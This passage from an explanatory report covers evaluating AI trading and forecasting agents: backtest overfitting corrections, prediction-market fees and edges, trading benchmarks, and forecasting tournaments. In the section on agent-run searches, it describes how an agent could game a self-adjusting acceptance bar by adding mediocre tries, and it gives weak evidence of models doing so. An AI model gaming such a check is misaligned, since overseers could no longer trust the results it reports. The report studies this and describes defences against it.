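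| 3 and 4 | B | 3 | Middle |

The winner finishes below the median in five of the six splits, so the probability is 83%. Try B has the best total return, but picking the past winner would have selected it in only one split. The measure evaluates the method of choosing a strategy, not the strategy itself.

This probability can therefore mislead in both directions. If every try loses money but the same one always loses least, the probability is near zero. If all the tries are equally profitable, the winner's later rank is a matter of chance and the probability is near 50%. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, note that the splits reuse the same blocks many times, so 12,870 splits contain far less information than 12,870 separate tests.

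### How much results shrink in practice

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading strategies with at least six months of later results for each. Users had written the strategies on Quantopian, a website for building and backtesting trading programs. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more backtests a user had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtested ones.

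Noise accounts for some of the weak correlation, since a six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, even a perfect forecast of them would explain only about 20% of the variation in six-month results. But noise in the later results does not explain why the gap grew with the number of backtests.

Investment funds show a similar drop. Bailey and López de Prado cite a 2015 analysis of every exchange-traded fund launched in the US from 1993 to 2014. The funds' strategies beat the market by about 5% a year in backtests before launch and roughly matched it after launch.

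Published research held up better. McLean and Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of stock returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the part due to luck in the original search, because investors may have learned of some predictors before publication. They attribute the further decline to investors who read the research and traded on it.

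Bailey and López de Prado take a harsher view and think most failures are more likely to be false discoveries. Their main evidence is a replication of 452 predictors by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which 65% failed even the ordinary significance test, which assumes a single try. However, Hou and colleagues removed the smallest companies, where many predictors are strongest, so some predictors may have failed for that reason and not because the original results were luck.

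An agent's backtest probably resembles those of the Quantopian strategies more than those of the published predictors. Academic predictors are usually backed by decades of data and checked by referees, whereas agent developers often choose among many variants using a year of data or less.

### Longer periods and broader stock lists

Choosing the test period and the stocks is also a form of selection, even if the author ran only one backtest. In 2025, Li, Kim and colleagues published FINSABER, a testing framework, and used it to retest LLM strategies that had done well in earlier papers over short periods and a few stocks. Over two decades and more than 100 stocks, most of the reported advantage disappeared. The LLM strategies held too little stock in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

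Most of those two decades fall before the models' training cutoffs. Any memory of the period should have helped the LLMs, so leakage cannot explain why they did worse.

The stock list can also introduce survivorship bias, as in rta-bench-1, whose list included only companies that stayed large. Suppose a strategy could have bought any of 100 companies. Ninety survived and returned 10% on average, and ten collapsed and lost 80%. The average over all 100 is 1%, but a researcher who starts from today's list sees 10%. Using the list as it stood on each past date, including companies that later failed, avoids this bias. Fund companies create the same bias when they close their worst funds and advertise the records of the rest.

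FINSABER deals with the choice of periods and stocks but does not correct for the number of variants that the original authors tried. Only strategies that pass a broader test still need that correction.

### When the agent does the searching

Researchers usually apply these corrections after a search ends, but Gençay built them into the search. An LLM proposes a trading strategy, the system backtests it on US stock prices from 2017 to 2021, and a critic uses the result to guide the next proposal. The system accepts a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds √V × K(N), a threshold it recalculates after every try.

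Of the 37 searches with this rule, 36 ended with no accepted strategy. All 16 searches without the rule produced a winner. Gençay then tested each search's choice on later data the search had not used. Every 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio contained zero, including the one accepted strategy's (−0.29 to 1.54).

The rule therefore stopped the system from reporting strategies that nobody could confirm, but the experiment does not show how often the rule would reject a good strategy, because Gençay did not plant any with a known edge. The intervals extend about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large edges.

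Putting the bar inside the search also lets the agent cheat by adding mediocre strategies to lower it. Suppose the search has made 30 tries, whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4. The bar is 0.4 × K(30) = 0.83. The agent then adds 30 strategies that all score close to the average. Doubling the number of tries raises K from 2.07 to 2.35, but the standard deviation falls to 0.28. The new bar is 0.28 × 2.35 = 0.66, so a strategy with a ratio of 0.7 that failed before now passes.

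Gençay tested this by inserting 30 such tries into twelve recorded searches, and the bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum value for V in advance reduced the fall to 0.05. Allowing the bar to rise but never fall removed the problem.

There is only weak evidence that models do this without being prompted. The median share of GPT-4.1's tries that were near-copies of earlier ones was 69% when the critic could see the bar, 65% when it could not, and 64% when it could see the bar but the bar could not fall. The differences fit the theory, but each median comes from only three runs.

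A simple stopping rule ended the search once the bar had been at or above the best result for three tries in a row. The search then took eight or nine tries instead of about 100 and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, with similar results on later data.

The way a search scores its candidates can also inflate the winner's score. Everesteer, which tests AI agents that trade futures, asked them to rank contracts by their return over the next 20 days. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026), some agents validated their models on randomly chosen days from the same period as the training data. In 26 of 28 runs, these validation scores exceeded the scores on private test data by more than 0.2, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1.

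The cause is that the 20-day returns overlap. The return that starts on one trading day shares 19 days with the return that starts on the next, so a model that trained on the first has already trained on most of the second. An agent that picks the model with the highest score on such days is choosing the one that best memorised its training data. When the validation days came after the training days, the median score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private result. When the instructions also required a gap between the two groups of days, no run scored more than 0.049 above the private result.

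The best of many agents can do far better than the typical one. At Everesteer's hackathon in New York, the best agent's simulated balance rose 75.6%, while the median agent's rose 33%.

### Objections to the correction

Most objections concern the assumption that the tries are independent. Two versions of a prompt may lead to nearly the same trades, so counting them as two tries makes the correction too harsh. In Gençay's searches, about 100 tries amounted to six to eight independent streams of returns by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. In the earlier example of a one-year Sharpe ratio of 3.0, the deflated ratio is 68% with 100 independent tries and 94% with seven.

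A common estimate of the effective number of tries is

effective N = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the tries' returns. With 100 tries and a ρ of 0.1, it is about 9. An evaluator who has all the returns can report the deflated ratio for both the full count and the effective one. Gençay advises against using the effective number during a search, because an agent could then lower the bar simply by adding copies.

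Another objection is that strict thresholds reject real skill. Koshiyama and Firoozye note that the standard corrections are designed for the worst case and lose much of their ability to detect good strategies. For example, with five years of data, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 passes at the 95% level about 72% of the time if it is the only one tested, but only about 3% of the time if it is one of 100 independent tries.

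This is a real drawback, but lowering the threshold would let in far more worthless strategies than good ones when most tries have no skill. A strategy that fails may still be good, and the researcher can freeze it and test it on new data, where it counts as a single try. For researchers who cannot wait for new data, Harvey and Liu suggest using a lenient threshold on the first part of the data and a separate test on the rest, then keeping only strategies that also pass the full correction on all the data. They warn that the separate test loses its value if the researcher adjusts the strategy after seeing the result.

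It is also unclear whose tries to count. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts should be penalized for tests that other people ran on the same data. The question is especially hard for LLMs, because their training data describes strategies that succeeded in the past. An agent that proposes buying recent winners on its first try is drawing on decades of other people's searches. No formula gives the number of tries to add for this, so testing on data from after the model's release is safer.

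### When the number of tries is unknown

Many investors halve a backtested Sharpe ratio. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2019) gives a partial justification. It models a researcher whose strategy has a true ratio of 0.3 to 0.5 but whose managers require 0.7. If the backtest falls short, the researcher adjusts the strategy until it passes, and the adjustments only fit noise. On average, the backtested ratio is about twice the ratio the strategy later achieves.

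Halving therefore makes sense for a strategy known to work, but it does not help decide whether a strategy works, since half of a lucky result is still above zero. Harvey and Liu reject the rule because it is too lenient on weak results and too harsh on strong ones.

A better approach is to ask how many unskilled tries it would take to produce the reported result:

1. Take the Sharpe ratio of the returns above the benchmark, after costs, and multiply it by the square root of the number of years.
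2. Compare the answer with the one-year column in the table of expected best results. About 1.6 corresponds to 10 tries, 2.5 to 100 and 3.3 to 1,000.
3. Count every model, prompt, stock list and period that the report mentions, including variants that did badly. This is a minimum, because authors leave some out.
4. If there is no complete log, assume at least 100 tries, or 1,000 if an agent searched automatically.

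For example, an agent with a ratio of 1.8 over two years scores 1.8 × 1.41 = 2.5, the score expected from the best of 100 worthless strategies. To pass at the 95% level after 100 independent tries, the agent would need a score of about 4.2.

Assuming 100 tries is a judgement, but the low cost of model calls supports it. At Gençay's prices, 1,000 tries cost between $18 and $68. An author who made fewer than 100 can show it by publishing the log.

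Evaluators can also check whether a result survives small changes to the settings. Sun and Lyuu tested every combination of two moving averages on a random walk. The best combination made only four trades, and its neighbours did much worse. On a series with a real pattern, the results changed smoothly from one combination to the next. If an agent's profit disappears when someone rewords the prompt or swaps two stocks, the profit was probably due to chance.

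## Turning a probability forecast into a profit in a prediction market

An AI forecaster can have a better Brier score than a prediction market and lose money trading there, or have a worse score and make a profit. The Brier score counts every question, while profit depends only on the questions where someone could trade and the price they paid. Developers who treat a better Brier score than the market's as evidence that their forecaster could trade at a profit may therefore be wrong.

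### When a forecast justifies a trade

An agent with forecast f should buy a YES contract only if

f > ask + fee

and a NO contract only if f < bid − fee.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% probability and the contract is quoted at 53 cents bid and 57 cents ask. The taker fee per contract is 0.07 × p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars, the formula used by the US prediction exchange Kalshi.

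| What the calculation includes | Calculation (cents) | Expected profit (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast against the mid-price | 60 − 55 | 5.0 |
| Forecast against the ask | 60 − 57 | 3.0 |
| Forecast against the ask, after the fee | 60 − 57 − 1.7 | 1.3 |
| The same trade if the true probability is 57.5% | 57.5 − 57 − 1.7 | −1.2 |

The trade breaks even at a true probability of 58.7%, which is about three quarters of the way from the mid-price to the agent's forecast. If the forecast is between 51.3% and 58.7%, neither buying nor selling has a positive expected profit.

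### Why accuracy and profit differ

A forecast has a better expected Brier score than the market if the true probability is closer to the forecast than to the market price. In the example, the halfway point between the two is 57.5%, but the trade makes money on average only if the true probability is above 58.7%. If it is between 57.5% and 58.7%, the agent beats the market's score but loses money on average.

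| Forecast | Bid and ask (cents) | True probability | Better expected Brier score | Profit per contract (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53 and 57 | 60% | Forecast | 1.3 |
| 60% | 53 and 57 | 58% | Forecast | −0.7 |
| 60% | 53 and 57 | 57.5% | Tie | −1.2 |
| 95% | 59 and 61 | 70% | Market | 7.3 |

In the last row, the forecast is 25 points too high, while the mid-price is only 10 points too low. The agent still profits because a one-contract bet is profitable as long as the true probability is far enough above the ask.

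In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, Hubáček and Šír (2020) prove a general version of this result. A model that is less accurate than the market can make money if its errors differ enough from the market's, and they propose training models for that difference instead of for accuracy. They leave the spread out of most of their calculations, but in a prediction market the spread can be larger than the edge.

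*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) measured both accuracy and returns on 1,367 Kalshi events that had resolved by October 2025. For each contract, a simulated trader bet $1 on whichever of YES or NO looked like better value given the model's forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Returned per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
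| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 scored slightly better than the market and still lost 5.7 cents per dollar before fees. Claude Sonnet 4 scored worse than Grok-4 but lost less. The rule makes the trader bet on every contract, even when the forecast almost matches the price, so a selective trader might have done better. It also gives cheap contracts a lot of influence, because $1 buys 50 contracts at 2 cents and a few long shots can determine the average.

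### What the exchanges charge

According to 0xinsider's *Kalshi fees explained*, every Kalshi market charges takers, at a standard rate of 0.07, and some also charge makers a quarter of that. Oddpool, a prediction-market website, adds that Kalshi rounds the fee up to the next cent. An agent that buys a single contract at 57 cents pays a 2-cent fee instead of 1.7 cents, and at 95 cents it pays 1 cent instead of 0.3. A test that trades one contract at a time should include the rounding.

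Polymarket uses the same formula with a different rate for each type of market, and makers pay nothing. The table applies the rates in force until 20 November 2026 to the 57-cent purchase above.

| Market | Rate | Fee (cents) | Profit if the truth is 60% | Profit if the truth is 57.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (standard), Polymarket crypto | 0.07 | 1.7 | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Polymarket sports, economics, weather | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
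| Polymarket politics, finance, technology | 0.04 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Polymarket geopolitics | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Polymarket scheduled new taker fees for that date, so a test on later trades should use the rate in each market's own listing. According to *Maker Rebates*, Polymarket returns part of the taker fees to makers, at a percentage that depends on their volume over the past 30 days. Polymarket's separate US exchange charges takers 10 bp of the amount paid, according to its *Trading Fee Schedule*.

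Brokers' fees can differ from the exchange's. InGame (2026) puts Robinhood's fee at a flat 2 cents per contract, about three times Kalshi's fee on a contract priced at 90 cents.

Under the formula, the fee in cents is highest at a price of 50 cents, but the fee as a share of the stake is highest for long shots. At the 0.07 rate, the fee on a 5-cent contract is about a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the stake. The fee on a 95-cent contract is also about a third of a cent, which is nearly 7% of the 5 cents the buyer can win.

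### Why the largest disagreements are often mistakes

An agent that ranks contracts by the gap between its forecast and the price puts its own worst errors at the top of the list. Suppose market prices are typically off by 3 points and the agent's forecasts by 6, with independent errors. The best estimate of the truth then moves from the price towards the forecast by only

3² ÷ (3² + 6²) = 20% of the gap

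A 5-point gap between the agent's forecast and the market price is worth about 1 cent per contract, but buying at the ask and paying the fee costs 3.7 cents. The agent would need a gap of almost 19 points to break even.

Even that discount is too small when the agent misunderstands the question. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a political scientist's agent that used Claude models to compare news with Kalshi prices. Its largest apparent edge was on Republicans winning both the House and the Senate in 2026, which it put at 52.9% when the market price was 20%. Its reasoning wrongly treated the election as already over. Giving that forecast a 20% weight would produce an estimate of about 27%, so the agent would still have bought.

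The agent made other mistakes with dates and context. It gave Tim Cook almost no chance of stepping down as Apple's chief executive before 2027, because it treated the deadline as a few days away when it was a year away. It gave the Labour party a 4.1% chance of winning the next UK election, while the market gave it about 25%. Adding the current date to the prompt fixed most date errors. An evaluator can look for such mistakes by reading the agent's reasoning on its 20 largest disagreements with the market, and by reporting profit separately for small and large disagreements.

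Showing the agent the market price may reduce these errors, but it can also make a weak forecaster look strong. A forecaster that mostly repeats the price will score about as well as the market but find almost nothing to trade. *AIA Forecaster* reports that the best LLM forecaster in an earlier benchmark scored 0.109 on prediction market questions with the price in its prompt, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price. AIA's own system scored 0.075, better than the price.

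### Shallow order books

The trading condition applies to each contract the agent buys, not only the first. The agent from the first example again has a correct 60% forecast and faces a hypothetical order book.

| Ask (cents) | Contracts on offer | Expected profit per contract (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 200 | 1.3 |
| 58 | 300 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 500 | −1.7 |

The agent should buy only the first 500 contracts, which cost about $297 and have an expected profit of $3.45. If it buys all 1,000, its expected loss is about $5, but a backtest that fills the whole order at 57 cents would show an expected profit of about $13.

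The largest markets are much deeper, so fees matter more than depth there. *Kalshi fees*, by the trading vendor River Markets, reports that a live order for 50,000 contracts cost only 0.11 cents per contract in slippage, about $55 in total. The taker fee was $598, and filling the order as a maker would have cost $155.

Forecasters may beat the market more easily where less money is at stake. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares markets with poll-based forecasts for the 2024 US election. Kalshi had better Brier scores than both poll-based models in all seven swing states. But across 24 district contests, FiveThirtyEight had a Brier score of 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241 (lower is better), and Kalshi did better in only four of them. The district comparison covers six days of a single election, so one shared polling error could explain the result.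 The district markets probably also attracted much less money, which would limit what a trader could earn from the better forecast.

### Money tied up until settlement

A buyer gets nothing back until the event is settled, unless they sell the contract earlier, which usually means paying the spread and a second fee. In the first example, a buyer who spends 58.7 cents earns an expected 1.3 cents, a return of 2.2%. That is a good return for a week, but if cash elsewhere pays 4% a year, the lost interest cancels the expected profit after about 200 days.

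Some apparent edges in long-dated markets are only the interest a trader gives up by holding the contract instead of cash. If cash earns 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today, and an agent that forecasts 100% would see a 4-cent edge at that price. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions. Feil and Nendel (2026) note in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that Polymarket paid 3.25% a year on some long-dated markets in July 2026.

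A simulation should report the return per day that money is tied up and should not let the agent spend the same dollar on two overlapping bets.

### Disputed resolutions

A contract pays according to its written rules and the exchange's reading of them, which may differ from what a forecaster thinks the question means. For example, Polymarket traders bet over $59 million on whether the company's US platform would go live by the end of 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), the company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, traders disagreed about whether this counted, and the question went to a blockchain vote.

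If the exchange has a probability d of resolving a contract the wrong way, a YES contract pays out with probability

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d

If d is 2%, this lowers a 60% chance by 0.4 percentage points and a 99% chance by about 2. The reduction matters most for near-certain contracts, because their buyers can win only a few cents.

A contract's written rules can also create a real edge. The Free Systems agent assessed a contract on President Trump adding himself to Mount Rushmore as underpriced, partly because an executive order would be enough to trigger a payout.

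### Makers and takers

A maker who bids 54 cents in the first example pays 3 cents less than a taker and, in most Kalshi markets, no fee. If the true probability is 57.5%, the taker loses 1.2 cents per contract after the fee, and the maker would earn 3.5 cents if that probability also held for the orders that fill. But limit orders in prediction markets face the same adverse selection as those in the bitcoin study. If the true probability averages 53% on the orders that fill, the maker loses 1 cent per contract.

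An evaluator can measure adverse selection by comparing each fill with the mid-price some minutes later. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) defines three quantities for this. The effective spread is twice the distance between the trade price and the mid-price at the time of the trade. The realised spread is the same calculation with a later mid-price, and adverse selection is the effective spread minus the realised spread.

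Suppose the agent's 54-cent bid fills when the mid-price is 55 cents, and the mid-price then falls to 52. The effective spread is 2 cents, the realised spread is −4 cents and adverse selection is 6 cents. If an agent's realised spread is negative on average, its limit orders lose money even though each one seemed to save on the spread.

Dalen argues that a tighter quoted spread may not help slow takers when news breaks, for example in a market on inflation figures when they are released. The only test so far uses synthetic data, so it shows how to measure the effect, but not whether it exists on real exchanges.

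Makers also carry a risk at settlement. A maker who has bought 1,000 YES contracts at 50 cents holds a $500 position that will soon be worth either $1,000 or nothing. Feil and Nendel derive quotes that account for this risk, for example by lowering both prices when the maker holds many YES contracts. In their simulation, this strategy cut risk substantially and gave up only a small part of the expected profit.

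### Two benchmarks that trade against recorded order books

*PredictionMarketBench* replays four Kalshi events from January 2026: one on the price of bitcoin, one on the temperature in New York and two on American football. Each agent has $1,000 per event and makes a decision every five minutes. It can trade as a taker, or post limit orders that join the queue behind the contracts already waiting.

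| Agent | Result over four events | Contracts traded | Result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agent (GPT-4.1 nano) | −$110.62 (−2.77%) | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |
| Simple price rule | +$66.68 (+1.67%) | 714 | +9.3 cents |
| Random trades | −$5.13 (−0.13%) | 83 | −6.2 cents |

The price rule, known as Bollinger Bands, buys when the price falls unusually far below its recent average and sells when it rises unusually far above. The LLM agent lost far more than the random one because it traded 25 times as many contracts, though it lost slightly less per contract.

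These results are weak evidence about either method because the bitcoin event supplied 96% of the price rule's profit and GPT-4.1 nano is a small, cheap model. The paper also warns that developers who keep tuning agents on the same four events will overfit to them.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded 38,666 Polymarket markets between 6 and 12 February 2026. Seven LLMs made predictions on the 5,097 markets that had news, an order book and a final result. A model could skip a market or buy a contract, staking $10 multiplied by its stated confidence. The simulator filled each purchase from the recorded order book, starting at the best ask and moving up.

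| Model | Correct predictions | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Accuracy was again a poor guide to profit. Trinity Large was right less often than GPT-OSS-120B and lost half as much.

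The two profits may be luck. MiMo's average return per trade was 0.02 times its standard deviation, so even with about 5,100 independent trades the t-statistic would be around 1.4. Gemini's would be about 0.7. Much of both models' return came from a few long shots that paid more than ten times the stake.

The test includes only markets that had resolved by 21 February, which may have made cheap YES contracts look more profitable than they were. A market with a much later deadline, such as the one about a civil war in Sudan, can usually resolve that early only if the answer is yes.

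PolyBench's profit formula also leaves out fees. At fee rates of 0.04 to 0.07, a taker pays 2% to 3.5% of the stake on a 50-cent contract and 3.6% to 6.3% on a 10-cent one. These fees could use up most of Gemini's 6.2%, but not MiMo's 17.6%. The simulated orders also arrive instantly, at the prices the model saw in its prompt.

Returns also depended on order size, holding up for orders of up to about $100 and falling sharply as orders approached $1,000. Reported yearly yields such as MiMo's 4,067% are meaningless because they assume that an agent can repeat a short bet all year with the same success.

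### How much to bet

An agent that is right about the direction can still go broke by betting too much. The Kelly criterion, named after the researcher who proposed it in 1956, gives the share of the bankroll that maximises long-run growth. For a contract that costs c and pays $1 with probability p, it is

share of bankroll = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

The stake depends heavily on the assumed price. In the first example, the mid-price of 55 cents implies a stake of 11% of the bankroll, while the full cost of 58.7 cents implies 3%.

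Forecast errors matter even more. For example, an agent might forecast 95% when the true probability is 70%, and be able to buy at 60 cents with no fee.

| Stake | Share of bankroll | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly stake for the true 70% | 25% | 2.2% |
| Kelly stake for the forecast of 95% | 87.5% | −26% |
| A quarter of the Kelly stake for 95% | 22% | 2.1% |

A full Kelly bettor grows richer over time only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by relative entropy. A bettor with small fixed stakes does not need better forecasts than the market to profit, so Hubáček and Šír's result does not apply to full Kelly betting. Many bettors stake a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount to protect themselves from their own errors.

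*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can turn probability forecasts into a profit over a whole season. The agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League at bookmakers' odds from shortly before each match. They had decades of past results and odds, could write and run their own prediction models, and had to place at least one bet on every match day. The odds included a margin of 5.3%, so a bettor with no edge loses about 5% of each stake on average. Each of five models played the season five times.

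| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The agents usually discussed the Kelly criterion, but in nine runs they had no systematic rule for setting stakes, and in seven they wrote code for the Kelly stake and never ran it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function, failed to call it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one match between Burnley and Luton.

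Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor forecasting, though poor staking made them worse. All five models were less accurate than the odds on the bets they placed. KellyBench therefore cannot show how well these agents would size their bets if they had an edge.

People did somewhat better. A person with two years of experience in football modelling gained 5.1% with only 39 bets, but the strategy would lose money 38% of the time by that person's own probabilities. A machine-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the experts' list of good practices, its average loss over three runs was only 0.7%.

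KellyBench covers a single season, so the 25 runs share the same matches and are not independent. All five models finished training after that season, and GPT-5.4's reasoning included a remembered result, Burnley's 0–3 loss to Manchester City. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow rules instead of memory and found no sign of cheating. Any leakage of match results into training would have raised the returns, so it cannot explain the losses.

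### Which price each test used

A simulated betting return means little without the price behind it.

| Test | Price of the simulated bet | Fees or margin | Limited by order-book depth? | Best LLM result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Quoted contract price | None | No | −5.7% per bet |
| PolyBench | Best ask and the offers above it | None | Yes | +17.6% on money staked |
| *PredictionMarketBench* | Replayed order book | Maker and taker fees | Yes | −2.77% of capital |
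| KellyBench | Bookmakers' odds near kick-off | 5.3% margin in the odds | No | −7.9% of capital |

The returns are not directly comparable, because some are per dollar staked and others per dollar of starting capital. Still, the only profits come from a test with no fees. Subtracting the fee from each recorded PolyBench trade would show whether either profit remains, and would need no new model calls.

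KellyBench also assumes that the bookmaker accepts every bet, which a successful bettor cannot rely on. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a football betting strategy that estimated the true probabilities from bookmakers' published odds. It made money in simulation and then with real bets, until the bookmakers began to obstruct the winning accounts. On an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a bettor trades mostly against other traders, so the size of a bet depends on what they offer.

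## Reading the results of live forecasting tournaments

A live forecasting tournament asks about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot remember the answers or find them in a careless search. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, works in four steps:

1. The organisers choose 500 questions and record the current price or crowd forecast of those that come from prediction platforms.
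2. Ten days later, forecasters submit a probability for each question.
3. The organisers score each question when its outcome is known and update the leaderboard every night.
4. New systems join the main leaderboard after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unreliable.

Forecasters place no orders, so a good score does not show that a model would make money trading. Many tournaments also give the model the market price, and the model can score well by repeating it. Most results are quoted when few questions have resolved.

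| | ForecastBench | Metaculus bot tournament | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 250 from prediction platforms and 250 from data series in each round | 300 to 500 a season, many written for the tournament | 20 new prediction-market events a day |
| Compared with | Superforecasters in 2024, and the market price | Ten professional forecasters | The market price |
| Price in the prompt? | Yes, for most entries | No | Yes |
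| Score | Brier Index | Peer score | Brier score and simulated betting return |
| Latest results | August 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2025 |

### ForecastBench

The platform questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only Polymarket takes real money, so no one could trade for profit at most of the "market" prices. The data questions ask, for example, whether a share price or the number of armed clashes in a country will rise by a certain date.

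The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

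Cassi's system also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline has not been updated since 2024. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

### Why scores from different dates do not compare

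Superforecasters and current AI systems have answered no questions in common. ForecastBench adjusts for this on platform questions by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions. It then converts the result to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. For platform questions, the calculation is

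index = (1 − √(C + difference from the market)) × 100

where C is the average Brier score of the market price over all resolved questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that C rose by 37% between April and August 2026, as harder questions entered the pool. The table shows the effect on three forecasters, with the missing index values filled in from the formula.

| Forecaster | Difference from the market (lower is better) | Index in April 2026 | Index in August 2026 |
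|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system in April | +0.0024 | 75.8 | 71.8 |
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | 81.5 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts never changed. Comparing Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly suggest that the humans were still ahead. Index values are comparable only if they come from the same day.

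Even on the same day, the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is well within the statistical noise. The superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 resolved platform questions and has a 95% interval of −0.035 to −0.002, while Cassi's interval is −0.040 to −0.006. The small sample is hard to see in the overall leaderboard score, which gives those 57 questions as a group the same weight as the superforecasters' 521 data questions.

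### The Metaculus bot tournament

According to Metaculus (2026), its main bot tournament runs three times a year with a prize pool of $50,000. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions, and the organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The bots can still look for prices on similar questions elsewhere.

Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team, usually by taking the median forecast, and does the same with the Pros. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck in the selection does not carry over into the comparison. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

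100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pro team's probability for it)

If the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 59.3%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
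| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) is the source of the last row, and the interval here is calculated from its p-value of 0.935. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be noise, but the remaining gap could favour either side. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its interval implies that scores vary by about 18 points from one question to the next. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with a t-statistic of 2 would take about 840 questions, or more than eight such seasons.

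A team's score is also a poor measure of any one bot. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros. In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. A claim about one agent should therefore rest on that agent's own score.

Bots look stronger in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading on 20 August 2026 and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville has been working with one of the competing AI companies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published in November, states that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results are better evidence that they equal top humans than that they beat them. Neither tournament's comparison with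 humans shows that an agent has information that market prices don't already reflect.

### How many questions an edge needs

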